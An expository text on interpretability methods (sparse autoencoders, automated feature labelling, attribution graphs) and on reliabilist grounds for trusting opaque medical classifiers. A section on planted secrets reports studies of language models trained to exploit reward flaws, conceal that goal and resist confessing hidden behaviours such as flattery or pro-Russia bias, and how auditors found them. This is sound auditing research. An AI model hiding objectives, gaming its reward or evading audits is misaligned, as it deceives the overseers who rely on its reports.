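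### Sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token by a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard for researchers to interpret the list one number at a time.

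A popular hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than there are numbers in its activations. Under this hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and only a few concepts are active at once. A *sparse autoencoder* is a smaller network trained to recover these directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and tests it.

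First, researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations *x* at one layer. Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens. The autoencoder then turns each *x* into a much longer list *z*, with 73,728 entries for Gemma-2-2B:

*z* = *f*(W_enc *x* + b_enc)

W_enc and b_enc are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and *f* sets most entries to zero, for example by replacing every negative number with zero. Each entry of *z* is a *feature*. The autoencoder next tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

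*x̂* = W_dec *z* + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make this loss as small as possible on average:

L = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, which penalizes using many features, and the researchers choose λ to set the strength of this penalty. Some newer versions limit the number of active features directly. Finally, someone reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature, for example as "legal terminology".

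The loss does not account for how the language model uses its activations. To see why this matters, suppose a network's activation vector *x* has only two entries, the first equal to 1 for French text and the second equal to 1 for legal text. Later layers use the first to pick the language of the next word and the second to pick its vocabulary. For a French contract, *x* = (1, 1).

An autoencoder with the features "French" and "legal" rebuilds *x* perfectly, with an activation of 1 for each and a penalty of 2λ. If we add a third feature, "French legal text", with the direction (0.71, 0.71), which also has length 1, it can rebuild *x* by itself with an activation of 1.41. The penalty is then only 1.41λ. If French contracts are common enough, training will favour the third feature, even though the network never treats French contracts as a separate category.

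Korznikov and colleagues tested how often autoencoders recover the right directions by using synthetic activations, for which the right directions are known. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them for each example, with some directions appearing much more often than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining 71% of its variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. The synthetic data fit the superposition hypothesis exactly, but nobody knows whether real language models do. The directions also appeared independently of one another, unlike the concepts in real text, and Korznikov and colleagues expect a more realistic test to be harder.

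### When one language model labels another

An autoencoder with 73,728 features has too many for people to label by hand. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to do the labeling. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A language model reads passages with a neuron's recorded activations and writes a label for the neuron. A model then uses only the label to predict the neuron's activations on text, and the researchers score the label by comparing the predictions with the recorded values.

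Korznikov and colleagues use a cheaper successor method to describe autoencoder features and test the descriptions. GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini then gets the description and 100 other passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The score is the proportion of passages it gets right.

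Researchers train an autoencoder to understand a language model, use a second language model to interpret the autoencoder's features, and use a third to check the second. All four models are opaque, so this is an almost literal case of the transparency regress.

But the series stops at the third model, because the researchers compare its predictions with recorded activations, which a computer can print out. Random guessing would get about 50 of the 100 passages right. If the model gets 90 right, the label must contain information about when the feature is active, regardless of how the two models work internally.

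A label can score high and still be misleading. Suppose a feature responds only to French legal text but is labelled "French text". All 50 activating passages are in French, and almost none of the 50 random passages are, because they come from an English collection. The label would score close to 100%, even though the feature doesn't respond to French novels. Researchers could catch this mistake by adding French passages unrelated to law, but they would have to suspect it first.

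Heap and colleagues found a more serious problem, which is that feature labels can score well even for a model that can't do anything useful with language. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models, which have from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns), and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels for the random copies' features scored about as well as those for the trained models. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, and the scores fell to roughly chance.

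This seems to happen because a random network preserves some of the structure of its input text. If a word always enters as the same list of numbers, it will activate much the same directions each time, and the label "the word *river*" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, it spread out more in later layers, as expected if the features were becoming more abstract, while in the random copies it usually stayed concentrated on a few tokens. The labelling score doesn't capture this difference because it measures whether a label predicts a feature's activity. A doctor who wants to know why a model gave its answer also needs to know whether the model uses the feature.

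### Attribution graphs

To find out how features lead to an answer, researchers have to trace the connections between them. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed a method for this at Anthropic. A language model's layers have two main kinds of component: attention, which moves information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues trained a *transcoder* to stand in for the MLPs. A transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP does to its input, whereas an autoencoder learns to rebuild a set of activations (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

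The transcoder's loss again combines an error term with a penalty for using many features. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model* made of features that people may be able to label. For an 18-layer test model, the largest version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts where the next token was very easy for the original to predict and prompts where its prediction was wrong.

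The replacement model's output differs from the original's half the time, so it can't explain much on its own. The researchers therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt they study. They add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's, and they freeze the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly.

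With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is a simple multiplication:

effect of *s* on *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

If *s* has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.4, *s* contributes 0.8 to *t*. The total input to *t* is the sum of all such contributions. The *attribution graph* is a diagram with a node for each active feature, token, error term and possible output, and arrows for the contributions between them. It can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the weakest parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then group similar features and name the groups.

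In one example, the model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" by producing "DAG" after the letter N. The graph shows three paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features for producing that word's first letter in the right position, and from there to features for producing "DAG". The graph gives far more detail than a heatmap over the words would. But "National" has almost no effect in it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly influences where the model directs its attention, which the method doesn't explain.

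The local model agrees perfectly with the original because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so the agreement is no evidence that the graph is right. Even a transcoder that had learned nothing would produce perfect agreement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the two models might use different mechanisms. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which, like LIME's straight line, matches a curve only near one point.

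Researchers can at least measure how much influence passes through the error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports two such scores for four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. The replacement score is roughly the share of influence from prompt to output that passes only through features and not through error terms. The best design scored 0.617, so about 38% of the influence still passed through unlabeled error terms. The completeness score, which is calculated from the inputs to each node separately, was 0.902. The replacement score is lower because a path with several steps has several chances to pass through an error term.

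Someone who believes the story in a labelled graph depends on a series of assumptions, and for most of them a direct check exists.

| Step | What the reader assumes | A possible check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording activations | The sample of text covers the cases of interest | Repeat with different text |
| Learning features | The model's concepts are directions, and the loss finds them | Try the method on invented data with known directions |
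| Labelling | The label fits passages beyond the ones in the test | Test it on similar passages that shouldn't activate the feature |
| Replacing the MLPs | The transcoder works the way the MLPs do | Change a feature in the original model and compare the effects |
| Freezing attention | The reasons for attending to certain words don't matter here | Study the attention patterns separately |
| Adding error terms | The unexplained part does nothing important | Measure the share of influence that passes through it |
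| Pruning and grouping | The discarded arrows and the choice of groups don't alter the story | Ask several people to interpret the same graph |

The last row still involves a good deal of human judgment. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, experts derived the final circuit from the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this labour, but that method would also need testing.

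### More than one correct explanation

When one explanation of a network passes every check, others may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this with networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. These algorithms give the same answers, so it seems reasonable to ask which one the network uses.

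Méloux and colleagues first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 that worked perfectly. They then listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logical operations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all. Next they used a stricter approach, which starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its steps. An algorithm passed if intervening on those neurons changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed, and together they matched the network in 159 ways.

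The problem was worse in larger networks. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

It's unclear how far this carries over to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from random noise the researchers added), so an explanation has very few chances to fail. A language model handles an enormous variety of text, and an explanation that has to predict its behaviour on all of it faces much harder tests. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the difference but reply, fairly, that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show that it does. They also found 3,209 circuits in the final layers of a somewhat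 larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation's fit to a model is well defined. Both positions can be partly right, because an explanation can fit or fail to fit even if several fit equally well.

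Whether a user needs to choose between competing explanations depends on her question. In every correct explanation of the XOR network, the output depends on both inputs, because no algorithm for XOR can ignore one, but the explanations differ on the steps in between. If every explanation that survives testing includes a medical model's use of the general practitioner's reassuring remark, the doctor can believe the model used it without choosing between the explanations, but she can't claim to know the algorithm. Many published explanations include that stronger claim, which on this evidence needs more support than a successful test of one candidate.

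### Ending the chain with an intervention

Researchers who doubt an explanation can change something inside the model and watch what happens. In the acronym example, they could suppress the features connected with "Digital" and see whether the model still produces the D. The result is a word on a screen, so the regress can stop there, as it could with the score for the blurred mole. The graph predicts the result beforehand, so the test can show that the graph is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues ran many such tests and found that the effects were generally of the kind their graphs predicted, with some deviations.

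But an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. Korznikov and colleagues examined a common test in which researchers edit a fact by changing features. The researchers replace the values of some features active on the word "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo", then check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language. A good set of features should let them change one attribute without changing the other.

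Researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had to keep every feature's direction close to a random starting point. The constrained versions scored 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 for the ordinary ones, and nearly matched them on labels, at 0.87 against 0.90. When the directions were random and fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Learning the directions therefore helps, but less than one would expect if the edits worked because the autoencoder had found the model's own concepts.

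The way features are chosen for swapping probably explains part of this. A program learns the choice by trial and error, and among tens of thousands of directions it can usually find some combination that produces the intended answer. A successful edit therefore shows that changing those activations changes the answer, but not that the model ordinarily uses those directions to produce it. Méloux and colleagues mention a related criticism by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, who argued that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway. Comparing the result with that from random features, as Korznikov and colleagues did, guards against some of these mistakes and again requires no explainer.

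### Models with a planted secret

Researchers can also test their methods on a model with a known peculiarity, much as physicists calibrated their detectors with known pulses. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the teams found it.

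Results from four teams and one model can't show which tools work, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with planted behaviours. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B, a publicly available model, by training it either on conversations that displayed the behaviour or on documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. With two methods at each step, there are four versions of each behaviour.

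An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The judge is opaque, but it compares guesses with a description the researchers wrote, and a person can check its verdicts.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools also worked without access to the network's internals. One used an auxiliary model to write varied text fragments for the investigated model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that used the network's internals were less effective. On models that were trained from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did worse with these tools than without them. Sparse autoencoders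 helped little on any type of model.

The internal tools did help in some cases. On one version of a model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it to features about AI governance and criticism of government. But two of the external tools each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. In another case, the hidden behaviour was writing code that only appeared to solve impossible problems. The autoencoder revealed a closely related feature, about the input format of programming contests, but the agent still failed to guess the behaviour. So part of the problem is how the agent uses the evidence, and a better investigator might get more out of the same tools.

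One of the more successful internal tools is an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It found the scepticism about regulation in 14 of 16 runs. An activation oracle is about as opaque as the model it explains, so premise 4 is true of it. But its record on models with known secrets gives auditors reason to take its reports seriously and follow them up.

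### Models whose mechanisms nobody planted

Tests on planted behaviours are useful only if real faults resemble them, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that they may not. Training a model on a narrow set of examples alters a small part of its internal representations in a way that researchers can often detect, while a fault that emerged gradually throughout training could be more spread out. Their results also vary a lot with the method of planting. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which of these types, if either, a naturally occurring fault would resemble.

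This uncertainty limits what a reassuring audit can show. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault of some kind. Auditors investigate it, follow up all ten of the agent's guesses, and confirm none. Suppose also that they never confirm a fault that isn't there. If the audit would find a real fault with probability *d*, the chance that one remains is:

0.1(1 − *d*) / [0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9]

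The chance falls from 10% to about 4.5% with the best tool's success rate, *d* = 0.58, but only to about 8% with *d* = 0.222. However, *d* cannot be calculated for a model that nobody has tampered with, because there is no list of its true faults.

The audits test whether an agent can identify what a model does, whereas an attribution graph is meant to show which features and connections produce the behaviour. An agent that correctly guesses "this model favours Russia" may not know which features or connections are responsible. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours, not mechanisms, and would have counted the guess as correct even if every intermediate label had been wrong. Korznikov's invented directions do provide a known answer about internal structure, but only in artificial data, not in a working language model.

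An auditor can justify the claim that a model has a fault more easily than the claim that it has none. If an autoencoder feature suggests that a model is biased against regulation, the auditor can ask the model about twenty laws and compare the answers with those it gives on other subjects. If the answers show the bias, the accuracy of the feature's label no longer matters. If she finds nothing, she can rely only on the audit method's track record, which comes from tests on deliberately planted faults.

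## Reliability as the alternative ground for trust

Auditors trust an investigation method because it has found faults in other models. Durán proposes trusting the models themselves on similar grounds. On his view, computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing the label "melanoma" when a reliable system produced it, even if nobody can follow the computation.

### From simulations to machine learning

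Durán first developed the view for computer simulations. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, asked how scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results when nobody can check every step. They compared the problem with one in mathematics. Nobody can check infinitely many whole numbers one at a time, so mathematicians use methods such as induction, which shows that a property holds for the first number and passes from each number to the next. Durán and Formanek wanted methods that would do a similar job for simulations, and they named four sources of reliability:

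- verification and validation, which check that the program calculates correctly and that its results fit the world
- robustness analysis, which tests it under varied conditions
- a history of successful and failed implementations
- expert knowledge

The underlying theory is process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with an example from Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert birdwatcher both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing. The expert can't describe the process her brain used, but that process usually identifies birds correctly, so only her belief is justified.

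Durán's 2026 chapter extends the view to machine learning. Under his Definition 2, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system produces outputs that are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. This requires people to have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it according to a range of reliability indicators. The "system" includes these people and their practices as well as the program.

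Reliability depends on what a system would do as well as what it has done. Durán follows Alston in treating it as a propensity to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases. A classifier that has labelled 50 easy moles correctly has a perfect track record but may still be unreliable, and another may be reliable before it has been used on any patient. A track record is therefore fallible evidence of reliability.

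The definition leaves the status of the indicators unclear. Suppose a student builds a mole classifier without validating it, and by luck it would be right about 99% of moles of every kind. Its outputs are usually true, but nobody followed the indicators. Durán declines to say whether indicators have some property that confers reliability or are only a means of achieving it. The view makes more sense if they are a means of achieving reliability and evidence of it. Careful validation makes a classifier more likely to be reliable and gives people a reason to think it is, but the doctor's belief is justified because the classifier is usually right.

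### Three types of indicator

The 2026 chapter sorts the indicators into three types.

*Technical performance* includes accuracy, error rates, data handling and choice of architecture. Developers can validate a program that predicts the course of a disease by comparing its predictions with the records of earlier patients with the same form of the disease. Failures also count, such as those of Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Durán lists its inadequate testing, cryptic error messages and lack of backup safety mechanisms as indicators of unreliability.

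*Scientific practice* covers the expertise and established knowledge that go into a system. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used BenevolentAI's software to look for existing drugs that might help. Using a knowledge graph, a network of recorded relationships between drugs, genes and diseases, the software identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug that inhibits a protein involved in the virus's entry into cells. Durán imagines a second system, BenevolentAI*, that suggests a drug from patterns in data without using any of this knowledge. He calls such methods "just a bunch of data analysis" and thinks they give researchers a weaker justification.

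*Social assessment* covers debate, replication and other scrutiny by the relevant communities. After the baricitinib announcement, Ennio Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as herpes, which would be especially dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The BenevolentAI team largely accepted the concern, and research on the drug continued.

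Durán says that good technical performance and scientific practice are each necessary but not sufficient for justification. He assigns no weights to his indicators and acknowledges that he has not settled what to do when they conflict. A hospital could use his list to decide what to ask a manufacturer, but could not work out from the answers whether a classifier was reliable enough.

BenevolentAI is also an awkward example for a theory about reliable systems. Large randomised trials later found that baricitinib reduced deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, and doctors who now believe the drug works do so because of those trials. Before the trials, one promising suggestion could hardly show that the software was usually right about drugs. A mole classifier suits the theory better, because it gives thousands of answers of the same kind and doctors can check many of them by biopsy.

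### Whether the view can do without transparency

Durán and Jongsma write in the abstract of their 2021 article that computational reliabilism "does not require transparency". *Transparent AI*, a commentary, takes them to mean that methods for making models transparent are necessary, though not sufficient, for trustworthiness. These positions are incompatible. If transparency were necessary, no doctor could be justified in trusting an opaque classifier, however reliable, which is the conclusion Durán and Jongsma set out to refute. They make the weaker claim that transparency can contribute to trust. Their abstract does use the phrase "necessary but not sufficient", but about the step from justified belief to justified action. Definition 2 removes the ambiguity by making a reliable system sufficient for justified belief.

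Some of the indicators still require people to look inside the system. Formal verification, for example, uses mathematical proof to show that code meets its specification. Judging whether a system makes good use of scientific concepts also requires knowing what it computes. Researchers can read BenevolentAI's knowledge graph, but a neural network learns its own features from photographs, and its developers can't look up whether it uses the idea of a ragged border. To claim that indicator, they would need an explainer or mechanistic interpretability. Transparency is therefore one source of evidence for reliability, so the two views are less opposed than Durán's contrast between internal and external justification suggests.

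### The face classifier

Durán uses Wu and Zhang's classifier of "criminal" and "non-criminal" faces to contrast the two views. He says that transparency may justify the belief that a given man is a criminal, while under computational reliabilism the network is unreliable because it has no connection with any accepted theory of crime. He associates the case with transparency because Wu and Zhang defended their results by citing the network's AUC of 0.954, which he treats as an appeal to the network's inner functions.

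AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "criminal" photograph than to a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. Durán takes the AUC of 0.954 to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly, but AUC measures only how well the scores rank the faces. If two convicted men score 0.8 and 0.7, and two men without convictions score 0.6 and 0.55, the ranking is perfect and the AUC is 1. But if the program labels everyone above 0.5 a criminal, it gets two of the four wrong. Wu and Zhang reported the network's accuracy separately, as just under 90%.

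Anyone with the scores and the correct labels can calculate an AUC without inspecting the network, so the figure provides no transparency. Durán's classification makes it an indicator of technical performance. Later in the same chapter, he says that Wu and Zhang had some indicators of this type, chiefly validation, and in his defence of reliabilism he uses the network as an example of trust based on an incorrect indicator. These later descriptions are more accurate. The case shows that trusting a performance figure alone is dangerous, which is a problem for a crude form of reliabilism.

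Wu and Zhang checked for errors by retraining the network on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This is good evidence that the original labels corresponded to some real difference between the photographs, but it can't show what the difference was. If the men without convictions had simply smiled more, random labels would have destroyed that pattern too.

Critics suspected this. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov pointed out that the "non-criminals" in the published examples seemed to be smiling slightly, while the "criminals" were frowning. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West noted that the convicted men's pictures were identity photographs supplied by the police, while the others came from the internet, where people tend to choose flattering pictures of themselves. Wu and Zhang had reported that criminals'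 upper lips were more curved and their mouths narrower relative to the nose. A smile straightens the upper lip and widens the mouth, so the network may have been detecting smiles.

The critics found this fault by looking at the photographs and asking where they came from, without inspecting the network. Creel would count knowledge of how people gathered the data as run transparency, and Durán lists data collection among his technical indicators, so the case doesn't favour either view. A test on smiling convicts and unsmiling men without convictions could have confirmed the fault. Durán's complaint that no theory connects mouth shape with crime is a reason to expect a fault, but it doesn't identify this one.

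Another example in Durán's chapter is more favourable to transparency than he allows. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of the models, a set of readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Doctors knew that this was medically absurd. Patients with asthma had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so sending them home as low-risk cases could have killed some of them. The researchers also had a more accurate neural network, but decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody could see. People found the problem because they could read the rules. Ordinary validation would not have exposed it, since the asthma patients in the test data had received the same special care.

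### Over what range of cases

Anyone who calls a classifier reliable has to say for which cases. Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman presented in 1998 as an objection to reliabilism. The process that leads a doctor to a belief belongs to many types, such as "reading a computer screen", "using a mole classifier" and "using a mole classifier on a dark-skinned patient's foot". These types can have very different success rates, and reliabilism includes no rule for choosing which rate determines whether the belief is justified.

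Suppose developers test a classifier on 10,000 moles and it labels 95% correctly, with 96% accuracy on the 9,600 moles on light skin and 71% on the 400 on dark skin. A doctor with a dark-skinned patient should clearly not use the overall figure. But she can't keep narrowing the group indefinitely. If she includes every detail of the case, she is left with a single mole and a success rate of either 0% or 100%, so every correct label, even a lucky guess, would count as the output of a perfectly reliable process.

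Definition 2, which refers to a system's outputs in general, has a different problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 moles are melanomas, and a classifier correctly labels nine of them and 891 of the 990 harmless moles.

| Label | Times given | Times correct | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Melanoma" | 108 | 9 | 8.3% |
| "Benign" | 892 | 891 | 99.9% |
| Either | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The system is right 90% of the time, so under Definition 2 the doctor is justified in believing the label "melanoma", even though more than nine in ten of its "melanoma" labels are false.

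In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (2024), Stefan Buijsman proposes to solve both difficulties by making the range depend on what the person believes and on how similar other inputs are to the actual one. For a "melanoma" label on dark skin, the doctor would ask how often the classifier is right when it gives that label to similar moles. According to Grote, Genin and Sullivan's *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Buijsman also requires the range to be wide enough that the connection between input and output is not accidental, which excludes a range of one mole.

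Buijsman's answer is a clear improvement, but it depends on a measure of similarity. Two photographs can show similarly shaped moles on skin of different colours, and we learn only from experience which differences affect a particular classifier. Smart and colleagues mention dragonflies, which find water by the way its surface polarises light. This works well until there is a pool of oil. Oil polarises light more strongly, so the dragonflies land in it and get stuck, which they could not have predicted from their earlier success.

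Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local doctors considered best. Agreement with local doctors doesn't prove that a recommendation is right, and Durán cites reports that IBM exaggerated the system's abilities. The example shows that a good reputation in one country may not carry over to another, but it is poor evidence that Watson was reliable anywhere.

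### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys objected to reliabilism in a 2020 lecture, arguing that a few terrible mistakes can discredit a system with excellent average performance. Durán calls this a core problem and replies to it at length. One of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software tried to convert a 64-bit number representing horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which can't hold a value above 32,767. The software had worked on the earlier Ariane 4, and the engineers reused it without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path. The failure hardly changed the software's average performance because it had succeeded so many times before.

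Durán's reply depends on why the error happened. If it was random, such as a one-off hardware fault, the users had "epistemic bad luck" and can go on regarding the system as reliable. To find out, they run the system again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic, and one of the reliability indicators has failed in one of these ways:

- **Inadequate.** The indicator holds only in some conditions. A face-recognition system may work well until a pandemic makes people wear masks. Users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or developers adapt the system.
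- **Incorrect.** People trusted the system for a bad reason, as they did with the face classifier. They should replace the indicator if a better one defeats it.
- **Missing.** Nobody thought of the relevant check. NarxCare, an American program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, flagged a woman called Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán wants the relevant community to debate such outputs and, if necessary, overrule the other indicators.

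Running the system again is of limited help in telling isolated errors from systematic ones. DERM's algorithm is fixed, so it should give the same image the same label every time, and even an isolated mistake about one strange photograph would count as systematic. A better check would be to take another photograph or try similar moles. A reviewer of Durán's article pointed out that a rocket launch cannot be rerun. Durán replies that Ariane 5 is better understood as a case of an incorrect indicator.

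Durán's categories are useful for investigating a failure, but they mostly apply after someone has noticed it, so they give the doctor little help in deciding whether to believe today's label. A reliabilist can tell her more simply that a justified belief can be false and that a small chance of error doesn't remove the justification.

Humphreys's objection still has force, because a serious error can do great harm and can also be evidence of a fault that will recur. The harm matters mainly for deciding whether to act on an output. Ariane 5's software would probably have failed on every flight with a similar path, so that one failure rightly outweighed the software's record of successes on a different rocket. This is again a problem of range, which a reliabilist can accept without giving up the theory.

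### Moral justification

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify belief in an opaque model's output, and think that calls for explanation on epistemic grounds may be misplaced. But they argue that some decisions also need a moral justification, which requires that people can contest the decision and hold someone accountable. A defendant can't add extenuating circumstances to COMPAS's inputs if its designers left them out. They would therefore surround such models with a moral "wrapper" of human procedures for hearing challenges and assigning responsibility. This argument limits what reliability can justify, but it doesn't undermine belief in a reliable system's outputs.

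Koskinen's concern about responsibility is closer to Durán's subject because it is about scientific knowledge. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen argues that existing accounts deal with either opacity, as Durán and Formanek's does, or agency, but not both. Durán's later emphasis on social assessment may be a partial answer, since it has scientific communities accept or reject a system. These communities can take responsibility for the tests they ran, but not for reasons inside the network that none of their members know.

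### What certifies the indicators

The regress argument can also be applied to reliability indicators. A doctor trusts the classifier because it did well in validation. She trusts the validation because biopsies supplied the correct answers, and the biopsies because pathologists read them. But pathologists can be wrong. Joann Elmore and colleagues (2017) compared 187 American pathologists' diagnoses of skin biopsies with those of an expert panel. The pathologists agreed with the panel in 92% of readings of clearly benign moles, but in only 43% of readings of early invasive melanomas. A classifier's score against such diagnoses therefore partly measures its agreement with fallible pathologists.

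Durán addresses a related regress. If a better indicator can defeat an old one, a still better one might defeat the replacement, and so on. He adds the condition that no further indicator undermines the replacement. An externalist can consistently say this, since the doctor doesn't have to know that the condition holds. But a defender of explainers could stop the transparency regress with a similar condition, that an explanation justifies belief provided nothing undermines the explainer. Durán and Jongsma would have to allow this because, as in the objection to their third premise, if reliability is enough for classifiers, it must also be enough for explainers.

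The clause also does not help a hospital choose a classifier, just as it would not help one choose an explainer. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people who act responsibly must justify their disposition to believe or disbelieve a system's results.

Grote and colleagues raise a more specific doubt, that a history of proper use and the trust of experts are good indicators only where a field already has settled standards. Machine learning often unsettles those standards, and judges, for example, still disagree about how much weight to give a risk score. Grote and colleagues therefore suggest that computational reliabilism may presuppose what it is supposed to provide, a better understanding of when models deserve belief. This is a fair criticism of the social indicators in new fields, but it matters less for diagnosing moles, because dermatologists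 already know how to judge a diagnostic test.

Durán's chapter refers readers to two critics of reliabilism about algorithms, Ramón Alvarado (who has a chapter in the same volume) and Eamon Duede. Duede argues that we trust an instrument because we can examine how it works. If a mercury thermometer has been right at 20 and 30 degrees, we can infer that it will probably be right at 25 because we know how mercury expands. We have no such theory for an opaque network, so we can rely only on its past successes. As Grote and colleagues report, Duede concludes that we need a new concept of reliability for these models but doesn't say what it should be.

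The indicators still have some value because they are of different kinds, so a mistake in one need not affect the others. A biopsy doesn't depend on the classifier, and if a mole labelled benign later spreads, no pathologist's opinion can override that evidence. But Duede is right that past successes are weak evidence about unfamiliar cases, and the mathematics of testing shows how weak that evidence is.

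### What testing can establish

Suppose a classifier passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, it would have had a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%, of passing them all. In general, the highest failure rate *p* that is compatible with *n* passes at the 95% confidence level satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
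| --- | --- |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% |

A 0.1% bound is impressive for everyday use, but much less so when errors are rare and serious. If a classifier makes a catastrophic mistake once in 100,000 cases, 3,000 trials have only a 3% chance of including one. The bound is also consistent with up to 1,000 failures among a million patients.

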